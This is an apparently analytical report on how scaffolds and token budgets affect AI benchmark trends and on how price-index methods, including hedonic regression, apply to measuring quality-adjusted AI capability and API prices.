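A scaffold fault is part of what a user gets, so a comparison of products should include its effect. It affects a trend in the same way as the provider faults discussed earlier.

The age of the models might matter too. The 34-point gaps involve models from 2025, while Dan and colleagues, like Liu and Han, tested models from 2026, which may need less help. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold. This held on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports a similar split among ten models. The more capable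 models gained less from a richer scaffold on software repairs but more on open-ended work in a code repository.

A reasonable guess is that models stop benefiting from a scaffold on tasks they can nearly manage without it, but still benefit on tasks they find hard. If so, replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones would keep scaffold effects in the trend. Nobody has tested this with the same scaffolds on several generations of models, and the studies above differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of model age.

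The choice of scaffolds probably explains more, because Liu and Han compared finished products that already share most of the useful ideas, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared a bare loop with an elaborate one. Removing a single mechanism can lower a score sharply when a task is long enough to need it. *MedicalHarness* switched off the summarising of old transcripts while limiting the input to about 65,000 tokens. Qwen3.6's score on browser tasks fell by 39 points because the transcript exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 attempts. The same change made no difference on short clinical calculations.

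The comparison between bare and elaborate scaffolds is more relevant to a trend over several years, as long as the early scores came from bare scaffolds. When two scores are from the same month, comparing finished products is more accurate.

Rerun noise accounts for many of the smaller gaps. Liu and Han calculate that a tester would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time with 45 tasks, and a difference of 5 points four times in five with 445 tasks. For example, in the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

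Finally, some of the disagreement is only about units. If two equally common scaffolds differ by d in their success rates, and the overall success rate is p, the scaffold's share of the variance in single outcomes is

d² / (4p(1 − p))

When p is one half, a 10-point gap accounts for 1% of the variance, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34-point gap would account for only about 12%. A forecaster needs the gap in points or logits, because that is what a change of scaffold adds to a trend line.

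### When rankings depend on the scaffold

A scaffold can matter for a comparison of models even if its average effect is small. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models when both run the same tasks. For a benchmark with n tasks, their measure is

(M + I/n) / (M + I/n + S + E/n)

where M is the variance between models, I is the variance from some models suiting some tasks, S is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. A value of 1 means that the scaffolds would rank the models identically.

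Across nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the estimates ran from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The uncertainty is large because most of the benchmarks have only two or three scaffolds. The 95% intervals for those two estimates are 0.00 to 0.58 and 0.63 to 0.95, respectively. Adding tasks doesn't reduce S, so even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, each a model together with its scaffold, are much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99.

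The measure also falls when the models have similar scores, because M is then small, so a low value doesn't prove that scaffolds have large effects. A benchmark with a high value can still have large exceptions. CORE-Bench Hard has the highest value of the nine, and it is also the benchmark on which switching between two scaffolds reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5.

At the extreme, a scaffold can do so much of a task that different models get nearly the same score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited a test of collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script without any language model scored 96.8. The grading also checked only the form of the submission, not whether the records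 were right. When the models had to handle these steps themselves and the graders compared the records with the true ones, eight models scored from 0 to 0.97. A trend line through the original scores would have been flat however much the models improved.

### From the scaffold into the weights

A developer can train a model to do what a scaffold used to make it do. For instance, early scaffolds included an instruction to plan before acting, and a model that has learned to plan no longer needs it.

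Suppose the old model scores 40% alone and 55% in a planning scaffold, while the new model, which learned to plan in training, scores 55% alone and 57% in the scaffold. The scaffold adds 15 points to the old model's score but only 2 to the new model's, so the interaction is 2 − 15 = −13 points. A forecaster who adds the 15-point model gain measured without the scaffold to the 15-point scaffold gain measured on the old model will expect the new model to score 70% in the scaffold, not 57%. A tester who looks only at the new model may conclude that the scaffold never mattered.

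Training can also tie a model to one scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, so that the two improve together in a way outsiders can't copy, though they say their data don't establish this. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models with extra training on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another, while the original models' scores varied far less.

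Among finished products, models so far seem to gain little from running in their own developer's scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, with 90% intervals from roughly 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better with DeepSeek's own scaffold than it had with the other three. These results are hard to reconcile with the large advantage that Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, unless that advantage was specific to the benchmark or to the scaffold Claude Code was compared with.

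Training a model in a scaffold doesn't have to make it dependent on that scaffold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Harness-Zero, a method that trains a model in a specialised scaffold and then runs it in a generic one. In the generic scaffold, the trained model outperformed the original model using the specialised scaffold, and it kept more than 80% of the behaviours that had been exclusive to the specialised scaffold.

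There seem to be limits to how much of a scaffold's benefit a model can learn through training. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, put small models into search scaffolds and trained "student" models on the transcripts. In bracket-matching problems and the puzzle game Sokoban, a student the same size as the original model never matched the model with its scaffold, whatever the amount or mix of training data, but larger students did. A same-size student could match a simpler scaffold, at least on problems like those in its training. On an arithmetic task, a model with a longer chain of thought matched the scaffold.

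The theorem uses the problem of deciding whether a map of one-way streets has a route from junction s to junction t. A scaffold can solve this by asking the model only whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions it has reached and continues until it finds t or has no new junctions to explore. For N junctions, this takes at most N² trivial questions.

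Without the scaffold, the model must answer from the whole map. A transformer, the standard design of language models, has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through it takes the same number of successive steps however large the map is. Under standard assumptions about precision, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it answers in a single pass, or after a short chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Deciding whether a route exists is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, and complexity theorists widely believe that NL is not contained in TC⁰. If they are right, training cannot make such a model answer correctly on every map.

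The proof concerns the worst case and short chains of thought, while current reasoning models write thousands of tokens. An experiment with the language model Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics is closer to practice. The model alone solved about 31% of the problems. With a scaffold that called it up to 85 times to write and merge solutions, it solved 43.6%. A student model of the same size, trained on the transcripts, levelled off near 36%, so it kept about two-fifths of the gain. Training more of the student's weights made little difference, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

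The conditions under which the gap closes matter most for trends. New models have often been larger than older ones or have reasoned for longer, so they could do at least some of what older models needed a scaffold to do. The same gain can therefore come first from a better configuration and then, a year later, from a better model.

### Scaffold progress over time

Most of these data compare scaffolds that were available at about the same time, but a forecaster needs to know how much scaffolds improved from one year to the next. In the earlier formula, where a setting bends a trend by g × d, the studies estimate g, the effect of changing the scaffold, but not d, the drift. Gundlach and colleagues state that the leaderboard has too little data over time to show whether scaffolds have improved. Public scores can't provide an estimate of d, because new scaffolds and new models have mostly arrived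 together.

Liu and Han provide two pieces of evidence on how scaffold updates affect scores. They ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and on the 45 hard tasks it came within one task of its result in the current release. They also cite a study that ran a fixed model in 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold and found no significant gain in score, though token use nearly doubled.

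Both results concern mature scaffolds and coding tasks, and 45 tasks are too few to exclude a gain of several points. Neither result shows how much scaffolds contributed when testers first moved from bare loops to finished products, which is probably when most of the improvement happened. The 35 releases would barely affect a trend in scores, but because token use doubled, they would appear as a step backwards in a trend in the cost of solving a task.

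## How price indices adjust for quality

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but does more, comparing the two prices shows no change, although buyers get more for their money. Statisticians have to hold product quality constant to measure how prices changed, much as a forecaster has to hold the inference configuration constant to measure how much the models improved.

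Adjusting a price for quality is sometimes easy. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002), a report on the US consumer price index, gives the example of a new gasoline that takes every car 25% further. If a gallon still costs the same, the price per mile has fallen by 20%, say from 5 cents to 4, and the statistician only has to price miles instead of gallons. Computers have no such unit, because one machine has a faster processor, another has more memory, and buyers disagree about what each is worth.

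### Following the same product

A matched-model index compares only items on sale in both periods. It holds quality constant because it compares each product with itself.

The statistician still has to decide how much each product counts. If p(i,t) is the price of product i in period t and n(i,t) is the number sold, the two standard answers are

base-period index = Σ p(i,2) n(i,1) / Σ p(i,1) n(i,1)

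current-period index = Σ p(i,2) n(i,2) / Σ p(i,1) n(i,2)

A Laspeyres index tracks the price of the basket bought in the first period, and a Paasche index tracks the price of the basket bought in the later period. Suppose a shop sells ten basic processors at $10 each and ten better ones at $20 each. A year later the better one costs $15, the basic one still costs $10, and the shop sells five basic and fifteen better ones. The Laspeyres index falls by 16.7%, and the Paasche index falls by 21.4% because buyers moved towards the processor whose price fell. The Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two, falls by 19.1%.

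None of this helps when quality improves through new products. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give the example of Intel's i5-6400 processor, which launched in 2015 at $182 and was replaced in 2017 by the i5-7400 at the same price. Both have four cores, but the newer one has a base speed of 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7. Among Intel processors priced between $200 and $299, the average score on a standard performance test more than tripled from 2009 to 2019.

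Between the third and fourth quarters of 2017, Intel withdrew 13 processors, launched 12, and kept 79 on sale at unchanged prices. A matched-model index for that quarter shows a change of exactly 0%, regardless of how good the 12 new processors were.

Matched-model indices worked better when sellers cut the prices of old products to compete with new ones. Intel usually did this before 2010. Adams and Sawyer cite a count in which every processor launched in 2000 and 2001 changed price within a year, compared with only 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2013. Personal computers from 1989 to 1992 show the same effect. In *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport found that the average price fell by about 11% a year, while a matched-model index fell by about 20%.

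A matched-model price index averages price changes over products sold in both periods, so it omits products that disappear. In Pakes (2003), *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, about 85% of the computers on the market in one year were gone the next. These tend to be machines that newer ones have made obsolete, so the index misses the largest losses of value. From 1995 to 1999, quality-adjusted prices fell by 15 to 19% a year, while matched-model indices showed annual changes close to zero. The gap was widest in 1998, when Intel's Pentium II took over the market and 92% of the previous year's machines disappeared. Quality-adjusted prices fell fastest that year, but one of the two matched-model indices rose because some of the surviving machines were early Pentium II models whose prices had gone up.

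### A worked example

Hedonic regression brings the new products in by estimating what quality is worth. The simplest version, the time-dummy method, fits

log(price) = a + β × quality + δ × (1 in period 2, 0 in period 1) + noise

Here β is the value of one more unit of quality, and δ is the period effect, or the change in log price at constant quality. The following example uses three invented processors.

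| Quality | Price in period 1 | Price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | not on sale | $20 |

The matched-model index shows no change because the prices of both old processors are the same as before. The geometric mean price rises 12%, from $14.14 to $15.87, because another $20 product was added. Neither figure reflects that $20 now buys quality 2.

The regression finds β by comparing products on sale in the same period. For each product, it subtracts the period's average quality from the product's quality and the period's average log price from the product's log price, then multiplies the two differences.

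| Product | Quality minus average | Log price minus average | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1, quality 0 | −0.5 | −0.347 | 0.173 |
| Period 1, quality 1 | 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.173 |
| Period 2, quality 0 | −1 | −0.462 | 0.462 |
| Period 2, quality 1 | 0 | 0.231 | 0 |
| Period 2, quality 2 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.231 |

The last column adds up to 1.040, and the squares of the quality differences add up to 2.5, so

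β = 1.040 / 2.5 = 0.416

One more unit of quality raises the price by e^0.416 − 1, or 52%. Average quality goes up from 0.5 to 1 between the periods, and the average log price goes up by 0.116. The period effect is what remains after subtracting the value of the extra quality:

δ = 0.116 − 0.416 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.092

and e^−0.092 is 0.912, a fall of 8.8%. The extra half unit of quality would have justified prices 23% higher, but they rose by only 12%.

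This identity can be rearranged into the earlier formula for a bent trend, b = m + g × d, with prices in place of scores and quality in place of the setting. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for AI services and uses the same identity to split each month's change into a price term and a quality term.

### One regression or several

The time-dummy method assumes that quality is worth the same in both periods, which isn't true in the example. Quality 1 costs twice as much as quality 0 in period 1, but a line through the three prices of period 2 rises by only 41% per unit of quality.

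Hedonic imputation drops the assumption. The statistician fits a separate line for each period and uses both lines to price the same basket. The period 1 line gives prices of $10, $20 and $40 for processors of quality 0, 1 and 2, and the period 2 line gives $11.22, $15.87 and $22.45. Prices fall by an average of 5.6% for the period 1 basket, which has only the first two processors. They fall by 20.6% for the period 2 basket, which also includes the newest processor, mostly because that processor costs about half of what the period 1 line predicts.

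| Method | Price change |
|---|---|
| Matched models | 0% |
| Geometric mean price | +12.2% |
| Time dummy | −8.8% |
| Imputation, base-period basket | −5.6% |
| Imputation, current-period basket | −20.6% |

The steepest figure depends on the $40 price, which is extrapolated because nobody sold a processor of quality 2 in period 1. The methods can disagree this much when there are only five prices. On Intel's actual prices for the end of 2017, the methods gave falls of 1.7% to 2.1%.

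In 2002 the National Research Council advised the US Bureau of Labor Statistics not to spend resources on the time-dummy method unless it found evidence of stable coefficients, because the value of a feature changes fastest in the markets where quality adjustment matters most. A new feature on video recorders, for example, added a lot to the price at first and much less once it was common. The Bureau nevertheless uses a time-dummy regression for microprocessors, and simulations by Adams and Sawyer support this choice. In samples as small as the real one, which had 183 prices, the simple time-dummy regression came closest to the true value, even when a rival formula defined that value, because it has fewer parameters to estimate. A version with extra terms for products entering and leaving the market did better only with more than about 500 prices. In the real sample, the estimated period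 effect for the quarter was −0.026 with a standard error of 0.036, so a fall in that one quarter could easily be noise.

The simple method can obscure a change of pace. Pakes found that a time-dummy index over 1995 to 1999 smoothed out the differences between years. In an average year, it differed by about 30% from the index with separate regressions. A forecaster using a single regression over many years would have the same trouble telling whether progress has sped up.

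Zhu fits the regression to a rolling window of 13 months of prices, keeps only the change between the last two months, then moves the window forward by a month and repeats. The index chains these changes together. A one-standard-deviation increase in capability multiplied a model's price by about 3.5 in the first window and about 1.9 in the last, so a single coefficient would have fitted neither end of the period well.

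Frequent chaining can let small errors accumulate, a problem known as chain drift. This may partly explain why quality adjustment sometimes makes prices fall more slowly. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, used neural networks to turn the descriptions and photographs of clothes sold by Amazon into numerical characteristics. From 2013 to 2017, their matched-model index fell by 3.12% a year, while their hedonic index, which they chained only once a year, fell by 0.98%. The effect of quality adjustment on computer prices is therefore a poor guide to the direction of its effect in other markets.

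### What a hedonic coefficient means

The 52% in the example describes how market prices vary with quality. *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (Rosen, 1974) showed why such a figure generally measures neither what buyers think a unit of quality is worth nor what it costs to make. Each buyer has a highest price they would pay for each level of quality, each seller has a lowest price they would accept, and a sale happens where the two meet. The line of market prices joins many of these meeting points, with different buyers and sellers at each, so by itself it reveals little about either group. It would trace out buyers' tastes only if all buyers were alike, and sellers' costs only if all sellers were alike.

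Pakes describes the price of a computer as its marginal cost plus a markup that depends on the competition. When a faster chip arrives, sellers of the previously fastest computers have to accept lower markups, so the coefficient on speed changes even if tastes and costs have not. In the regressions for personal computers, part of the effect of speed switched from positive to negative between years.

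The predicted prices were much steadier, with an average fall of between 15.6% and 17.6% a year across several versions of the regression. Expensive computers tend to have more of every feature, so the data can't show which feature accounts for the higher price, but they can be used to predict the price of the whole machine fairly well. Pakes also tried adjusting the prices of individual machines with the separate coefficients, and the resulting indices varied from plus to minus a thousand percent or more. Correcting a benchmark score with a single published figure for the effect of tokens could be similarly unreliable.

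Unrecorded characteristics also bias the result. If the new processor in the example also uses less power, and the regression leaves power out, the true price fall is larger than 8.8%. Erickson and Pakes (2008), in *An Experimental Component Index for the CPI*, corrected for unmeasured characteristics of televisions and found that matched-model methods understate the rate of price decline by more than 20%. Their correction was much larger than that of an ordinary hedonic index.

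Statisticians sometimes include brand as a variable to stand in for characteristics they couldn't measure. The National Research Council worried that brand variables would pick up the effects of other characteristics. One study of microwave ovens found that the brands with the highest prices, other things being equal, needed the most repairs.

Even with a perfect regression, the index would leave out the gain to buyers who would have paid far more for the new product than it costs. According to Pakes, a base-period hedonic index is an upper bound on the change in the cost of living under fairly mild conditions.

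### Turning the method round

The same regression could measure AI progress at constant configuration if the score replaced the price and the configuration replaced quality. This use of the regression is based on an analogy with price indices and is not an established method. Zhu's index is similar, but it tracks prices and uses capability to measure quality, whereas this regression would track capability.

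Each row of data is the score of one model on one benchmark in one configuration:

logit(score) = benchmark effect + period effect + b × log₂(tokens) + scaffold effect + noise

The benchmark effect accounts for how hard the test is. The coefficient b is the gain from doubling the token budget, and the scaffold effect is the advantage of a scaffold over a reference scaffold. The period effect depends on when the developer released the model. Its rise from one period to the next is the estimated progress with the configuration held constant.

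"Tokens" here has to mean the budget that the tester allows, because the number a model actually uses depends partly on the model. If a newer model gets the same score as an older one with half the tokens, a regression on tokens used would show progress of b, and a regression on the budget would show none. Either kind of progress is reasonable to measure.

Here is an invented case in which all the models use the same scaffold.

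| Token budget | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | not tested |
| 4 million | 40% | 52% |
| 16 million | not tested | 62% |

The record goes from 40% to 62%, a gain of 0.90 logits. Within each year, two doublings of the budget add a little over 0.4 logits, so b is 0.213. The average logit rises by 0.911 between the years, and the average budget rises by two doublings. The period effect is

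0.911 − 0.213 × 2 = 0.49

so a little more than half of the record's gain remains at a constant budget.

In the simpler matched version, the tester runs successive models in one unchanged configuration and compares their scores. In the table, this means using only the row for 4 million tokens, where the score rises from 40% to 52%, again a gain of 0.49 logits. The two methods always agree in a table this small, but with more data they can differ, because the regression also uses configurations tested in only one of the years.

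In some ways the matched version should work better for AI than for processors. Intel stops selling old chips, but a tester can keep using the same scaffold and token budget for as long as the software runs. Economists also can't make Intel sell the same chip with one extra core to see how the price changes, whereas testers can easily double the token budget of the same model. A value of b from such a test is a real effect of the budget on that model, without the markups that muddle hedonic prices.

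When an old configuration is no longer worth running, a tester could borrow a method called overlap pricing. Statisticians record the prices of the old and new products together for one period, then use the old product for comparisons with earlier periods and the new one for comparisons with later periods. Suppose a 2025 model scores 40% in the old scaffold, a 2026 model scores 52% in the old scaffold and 60% in the new one, and a 2027 model scores 70% in the new one. The gains from 40% to 52% and from 60% to 70% are 0.49 and 0.44 logits, or 0.93 in total. The raw rise from 40% to 70% is 1.25 logits, and the remaining 0.33 is the effect of the new scaffold on the 2026 model. Overlap pricing can hide a new product's advantage in the same way, which is a fault in a price index but suits a tester who wants to remove the scaffold's effect.

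### Where the analogy strains

Testers choose a configuration after they have seen the model, whereas a processor's core count is the same for every buyer. If testers give the largest budgets to the strongest models, large budgets will go with high scores partly because the models are better. The regression then overestimates b and subtracts real progress along with the effect of the budget. In the example, if b were 0.3 instead of 0.213, the period effect would drop from 0.49 to 0.31.

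A better estimate of b uses only models tested at several budgets and gives each model its own constant. The average of these constants for each release period is the period effect. Scaffold effects need the same care, because if a scaffold runs only its own developer's models, its estimated effect can include those models' strengths, just as a brand name's estimated effect can include the quality of its products. Unrecorded improvements, such as better prompts or fewer provider faults, end up in the period effect and make model improvement look faster than it was.

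Old models also can't use some new scaffolds. A model that never learned to make tool calls has no meaningful score in a scaffold that depends on them, but a regression will still predict one. The $40 processor example has the same problem. In extreme cases, the new scaffold resembles what the National Research Council calls a truly new good, such as the first mobile phones, for which hedonic methods are little help. A new model may also do badly in an old scaffold, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in CORE-Agent, so a matched comparison in an old configuration can understate how much better the new model is in the configurations people now use.

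Pakes checked a computer price index by recalculating it without the machines whose characteristics lay outside the range on sale the following year, and the result hardly changed. A forecaster could usefully run the same kind of check by dropping the configurations that testers used in only one period. If the period effect then changes a lot, it depends on extrapolation.

The most awkward difference is that b grows as models learn to use tokens, as it did on half of the benchmarks in the AISI study. Suppose that the 2026 models in the example score 70% with 16 million tokens instead of 62%. Each doubling is now worth 0.38 logits to them, against 0.22 for the 2025 models. Extending both lines over all three budgets gives the progress at each:

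| Token budget | Progress from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 logits |
| 4 million | 0.49 logits |
| 16 million | 0.81 logits |

The simple regression still gives a period effect of 0.49, which is correct for only one of the three budgets, 4 million tokens. Fitting a separate regression for each year, as in hedonic imputation, shows how progress varies with budget. Progress averages 0.32 logits over the 2025 budgets of 1 and 4 million tokens (the base-period basket) and 0.65 over the 2026 budgets (the current-period basket). The gap comes from the same interaction as in the four-cell example. The average of the two figures is 0.49, but a forecaster who expects budgets to keep growing will find the current-period figure more useful, and should report the budgets along with it.

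## What quality-adjusted indices of AI prices have found

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling range from 7% a year to a factor of 900 a year, mostly because they hold different things constant. Zhu's index is the closest to the regressions in the last section. Zhu also tested how much the result depends on the capability scale used, which matters for any trend in AI capability.

### Building the index

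Zhu's index covers text and code models that companies sell through APIs. It uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from February 2024 to August 2026, with most of the prices taken from web pages saved in the Internet Archive. Each is a list price per million tokens, averaged with input weighted three to one over output. The index excludes private discounts because they are not published.

To measure quality, Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 published scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. For model m on benchmark k,

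logit(score) = a(k) × (θ(m) − d(k)) + noise

Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.449 logits, or about 11 percentage points for a score near 50%.

No single benchmark covers all the models, because old benchmarks become too easy and testers stop using them. Ten "anchor" benchmarks therefore link older and newer models. Each has at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after, and still distinguishes between recent models. Zhu fitted the scale to these ten first, fixed their values of a and d, and then placed all the other benchmarks and models relative to them, so an error in an anchor affects the whole scale.

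The equation has no term for inference configuration. About a quarter of the scores come from the models' own developers, a third from outside leaderboards and another quarter from Epoch AI's tests, so their token budgets and scaffolds probably differ a lot. If testers ran newer models with larger token budgets or better scaffolds, θ includes part of the resulting gain in scores.

Using the rolling 13-month regressions described earlier, Zhu found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89 in logs). A matched-model index fell by 7% a year over the same months (0.07 in logs).

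An earlier version of the paper gave 0.73 for a period that ran one month longer, through August 2026. August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared, and 233 of August's 242 were new. The median price change was zero for the 203 models priced in both months, so Zhu attributed the change in the index to the change of source and ended the main series in July.

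### A fall without price cuts

Zhu splits the fall into a price term and a quality term, as in the processor example. The price term added 0.07 a year because the average posted price rose, and the quality term subtracted 0.58. The quality term is the gain in average capability times β, the rise in log price for one standard deviation of capability. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, and the median β was 0.56. The whole fall therefore came from better models going on sale at similar prices.

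It arrived in steps, and three months account for 63% of it.

| Month | Change in log index | New models that contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini |

In each of these months, the models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.002. The index fell by 0.81 from January to December 2025, then rose by 0.05 in the first seven months of 2026, a change too small to distinguish from zero. An annual rate describes neither period well. The rate also depends on which launches fall inside the window. Starting the window one month later, after the February step, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

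### Old models keep their prices and lose their buyers

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows what happens to older models, using reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing one line of code. The data cover 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026.

After its launch period, the typical leading version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Sellers changed a version's list price in only 3.5% of weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose price never changed, had more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

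As with Intel's processors after 2010, a matched-model index stays almost flat while the buyers leave.

A leading version lost share fastest in programming, where its share halved in nine weeks. Halving took seven months in role-play, and the share didn't decline in translation. Translators apparently have little use for the extra capability that programmers pay for, so any single price for a unit of capability averages over buyers who value it very differently.

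Zhang and colleagues also built a hedonic index, which fell by 71% a year, or 1.24 in logs. It controls for capability, speed, context window, open weights and reasoning, and weights each model by the number of tokens sold. Their matched-model index fell by 14% a year without token weighting but rose by 11% with it, because two popular models became more expensive after launching at low prices. The average price customers paid per token fell by 17% a year, so they got most of the improvement as better models rather than lower prices.

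The models that people buy may explain much of the gap between 71% and Zhu's 40%, which is a fall of 0.51 a year in logs. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, Zhu found a fall of 1.94 a year in logs before weighting by use and 3.07 after. Most of the increase from 0.51 appears before weighting, which suggests that the choice of models matters more than the weights. This check also used one regression for the whole year and covers few models, so it is weak evidence on the size of the effect. OpenRouter's customers are probably also quicker than most to switch to a better or cheaper model.

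### The ranking holds and the distances change

When a regression uses estimated capability, random error in the estimate makes capability look less closely related to price than it is. This lowers β and therefore the measured fall in price. Zhu compared three ways of handling this error.

The main one, chosen in advance, draws 20 plausible values of θ for each model from the range that its benchmark scores allow. The draws ignore prices, which reduces β to about 0.61 of its value without them. The second treatment uses the best estimate of θ as if it were exact. The third, called regression calibration, pulls each estimate toward the average μ of the models that entered the market in the same month:

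adjusted θ = μ + λ × (θ − μ), where λ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the model's standard error and τ² is the variance of true capability within such a group, which Zhu put at 0.275. A model with the median standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance from the average, while one with a standard error of 1 keeps 22%.

Zhu also checked the scale for benchmarks that favour newer models. Two models with the same θ should get about the same score on any given benchmark, regardless of release date. If newer models regularly score higher on one benchmark than their θ predicts, something besides general capability is helping them, and they may have seen its questions in training.

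The best test would compare models from before and after each benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly all the models. Zhu instead compared models by release year, which was possible for nine anchors, and six of them failed. That doesn't prove that their questions leaked, because practice on similar tasks would produce much the same result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such practice explained newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K.

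Rebuilding the scale without the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the models' ranking (rank correlation 0.998) but had a large effect on the price index. The table gives the index's annual fall, in logs.

| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
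| Best estimate taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

In the last row, the rise in average capability over the 18 months hardly changed, at 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and 1.55 without the six. But the median β, the price of a unit of capability, fell from 1.00 to 0.48 because the new scale spaces out the models on sale in the same month differently. Multiplying the capability gain by β and dividing by 1.5 years gives a quality term of roughly 0.99 a year with all ten anchors and 0.50 without the six (the exact figures, summed month by month, are 0.96 and 0.46).

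The early part of the scale changed most. β fell from 1.24 to 0.27 in the first 13-month window, but only from 0.63 to 0.49 in the last. Developers had reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% of those on the other benchmarks.

A trend in capability also depends on the distances between scores. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on one capability scale and 0, 1.4, 2.4 and 3 on another. On the first scale, progress is steady and a forecaster would predict 4 for the next year. On the second, the annual gain shrinks from 1.4 to 1.0 to 0.6, and continuing that pattern gives 3.2. Both scales rank the models identically, so we can't choose between the two forecasts by comparing rankings.

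Makers of capability scales often check them by comparing rankings. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models, but Zhu notes that almost any competent measure would pass such a test. A much better test is to refit the scale without the suspect benchmarks and see whether the slope changes. The average gain over Zhu's 18 months passes this test, at 1.48 against 1.55 standard deviations, but this is little evidence that the scale has the right spacing over a longer period.

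The OECD uses a formula to set the distances between quality levels. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) describes its indicators of AI prices and quality, which cover several types of model. In the OECD's *AIKoD data*, speech-recognition quality is one minus the share of words that the model gets wrong. Halving the errors from 10% to 5% raises quality from 0.90 to 0.95, a gain of less than 6%. In logits, quality rises from 2.20 to 2.94. Neither spacing is more correct in general, since the value of fewer errors depends on the job. Zhu reports that the OECD's combined quality-adjusted price fell by about 80% from March 2023 to January 2025, which is 0.88 a year in logs.

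### Price per token and price per task

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to run if it uses many more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared list prices with actual costs for eight leading reasoning models on twelve kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by a factor of up to 28. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more over all the tasks, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens. Costs were also hard to predict, because the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when the same model answered the same query repeatedly.

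An invented example shows how an index of token prices can go wrong. An old model and a new one both cost $10 per million tokens. The old model uses 10,000 tokens per task, while the new one uses 40,000 because it reasons for longer. The longer reasoning makes the new model one unit better on the capability scale, and in this example one unit of capability normally doubles a price.

| | Normal price for the new model's quality | Actual price | Quality-adjusted change |
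|---|---|---|---|
| Per million tokens | $20 | $10 | −50% |
| Per task | $0.20 | $0.40 | +100% |

The per-token index counts the benefit of longer reasoning as quality but leaves out the cost of the extra tokens. Effort settings have the same effect in Zhu's data, because a model's settings can differ in capability but share one price per token. Part of the measured fall in quality-adjusted prices could therefore come from models using more tokens.

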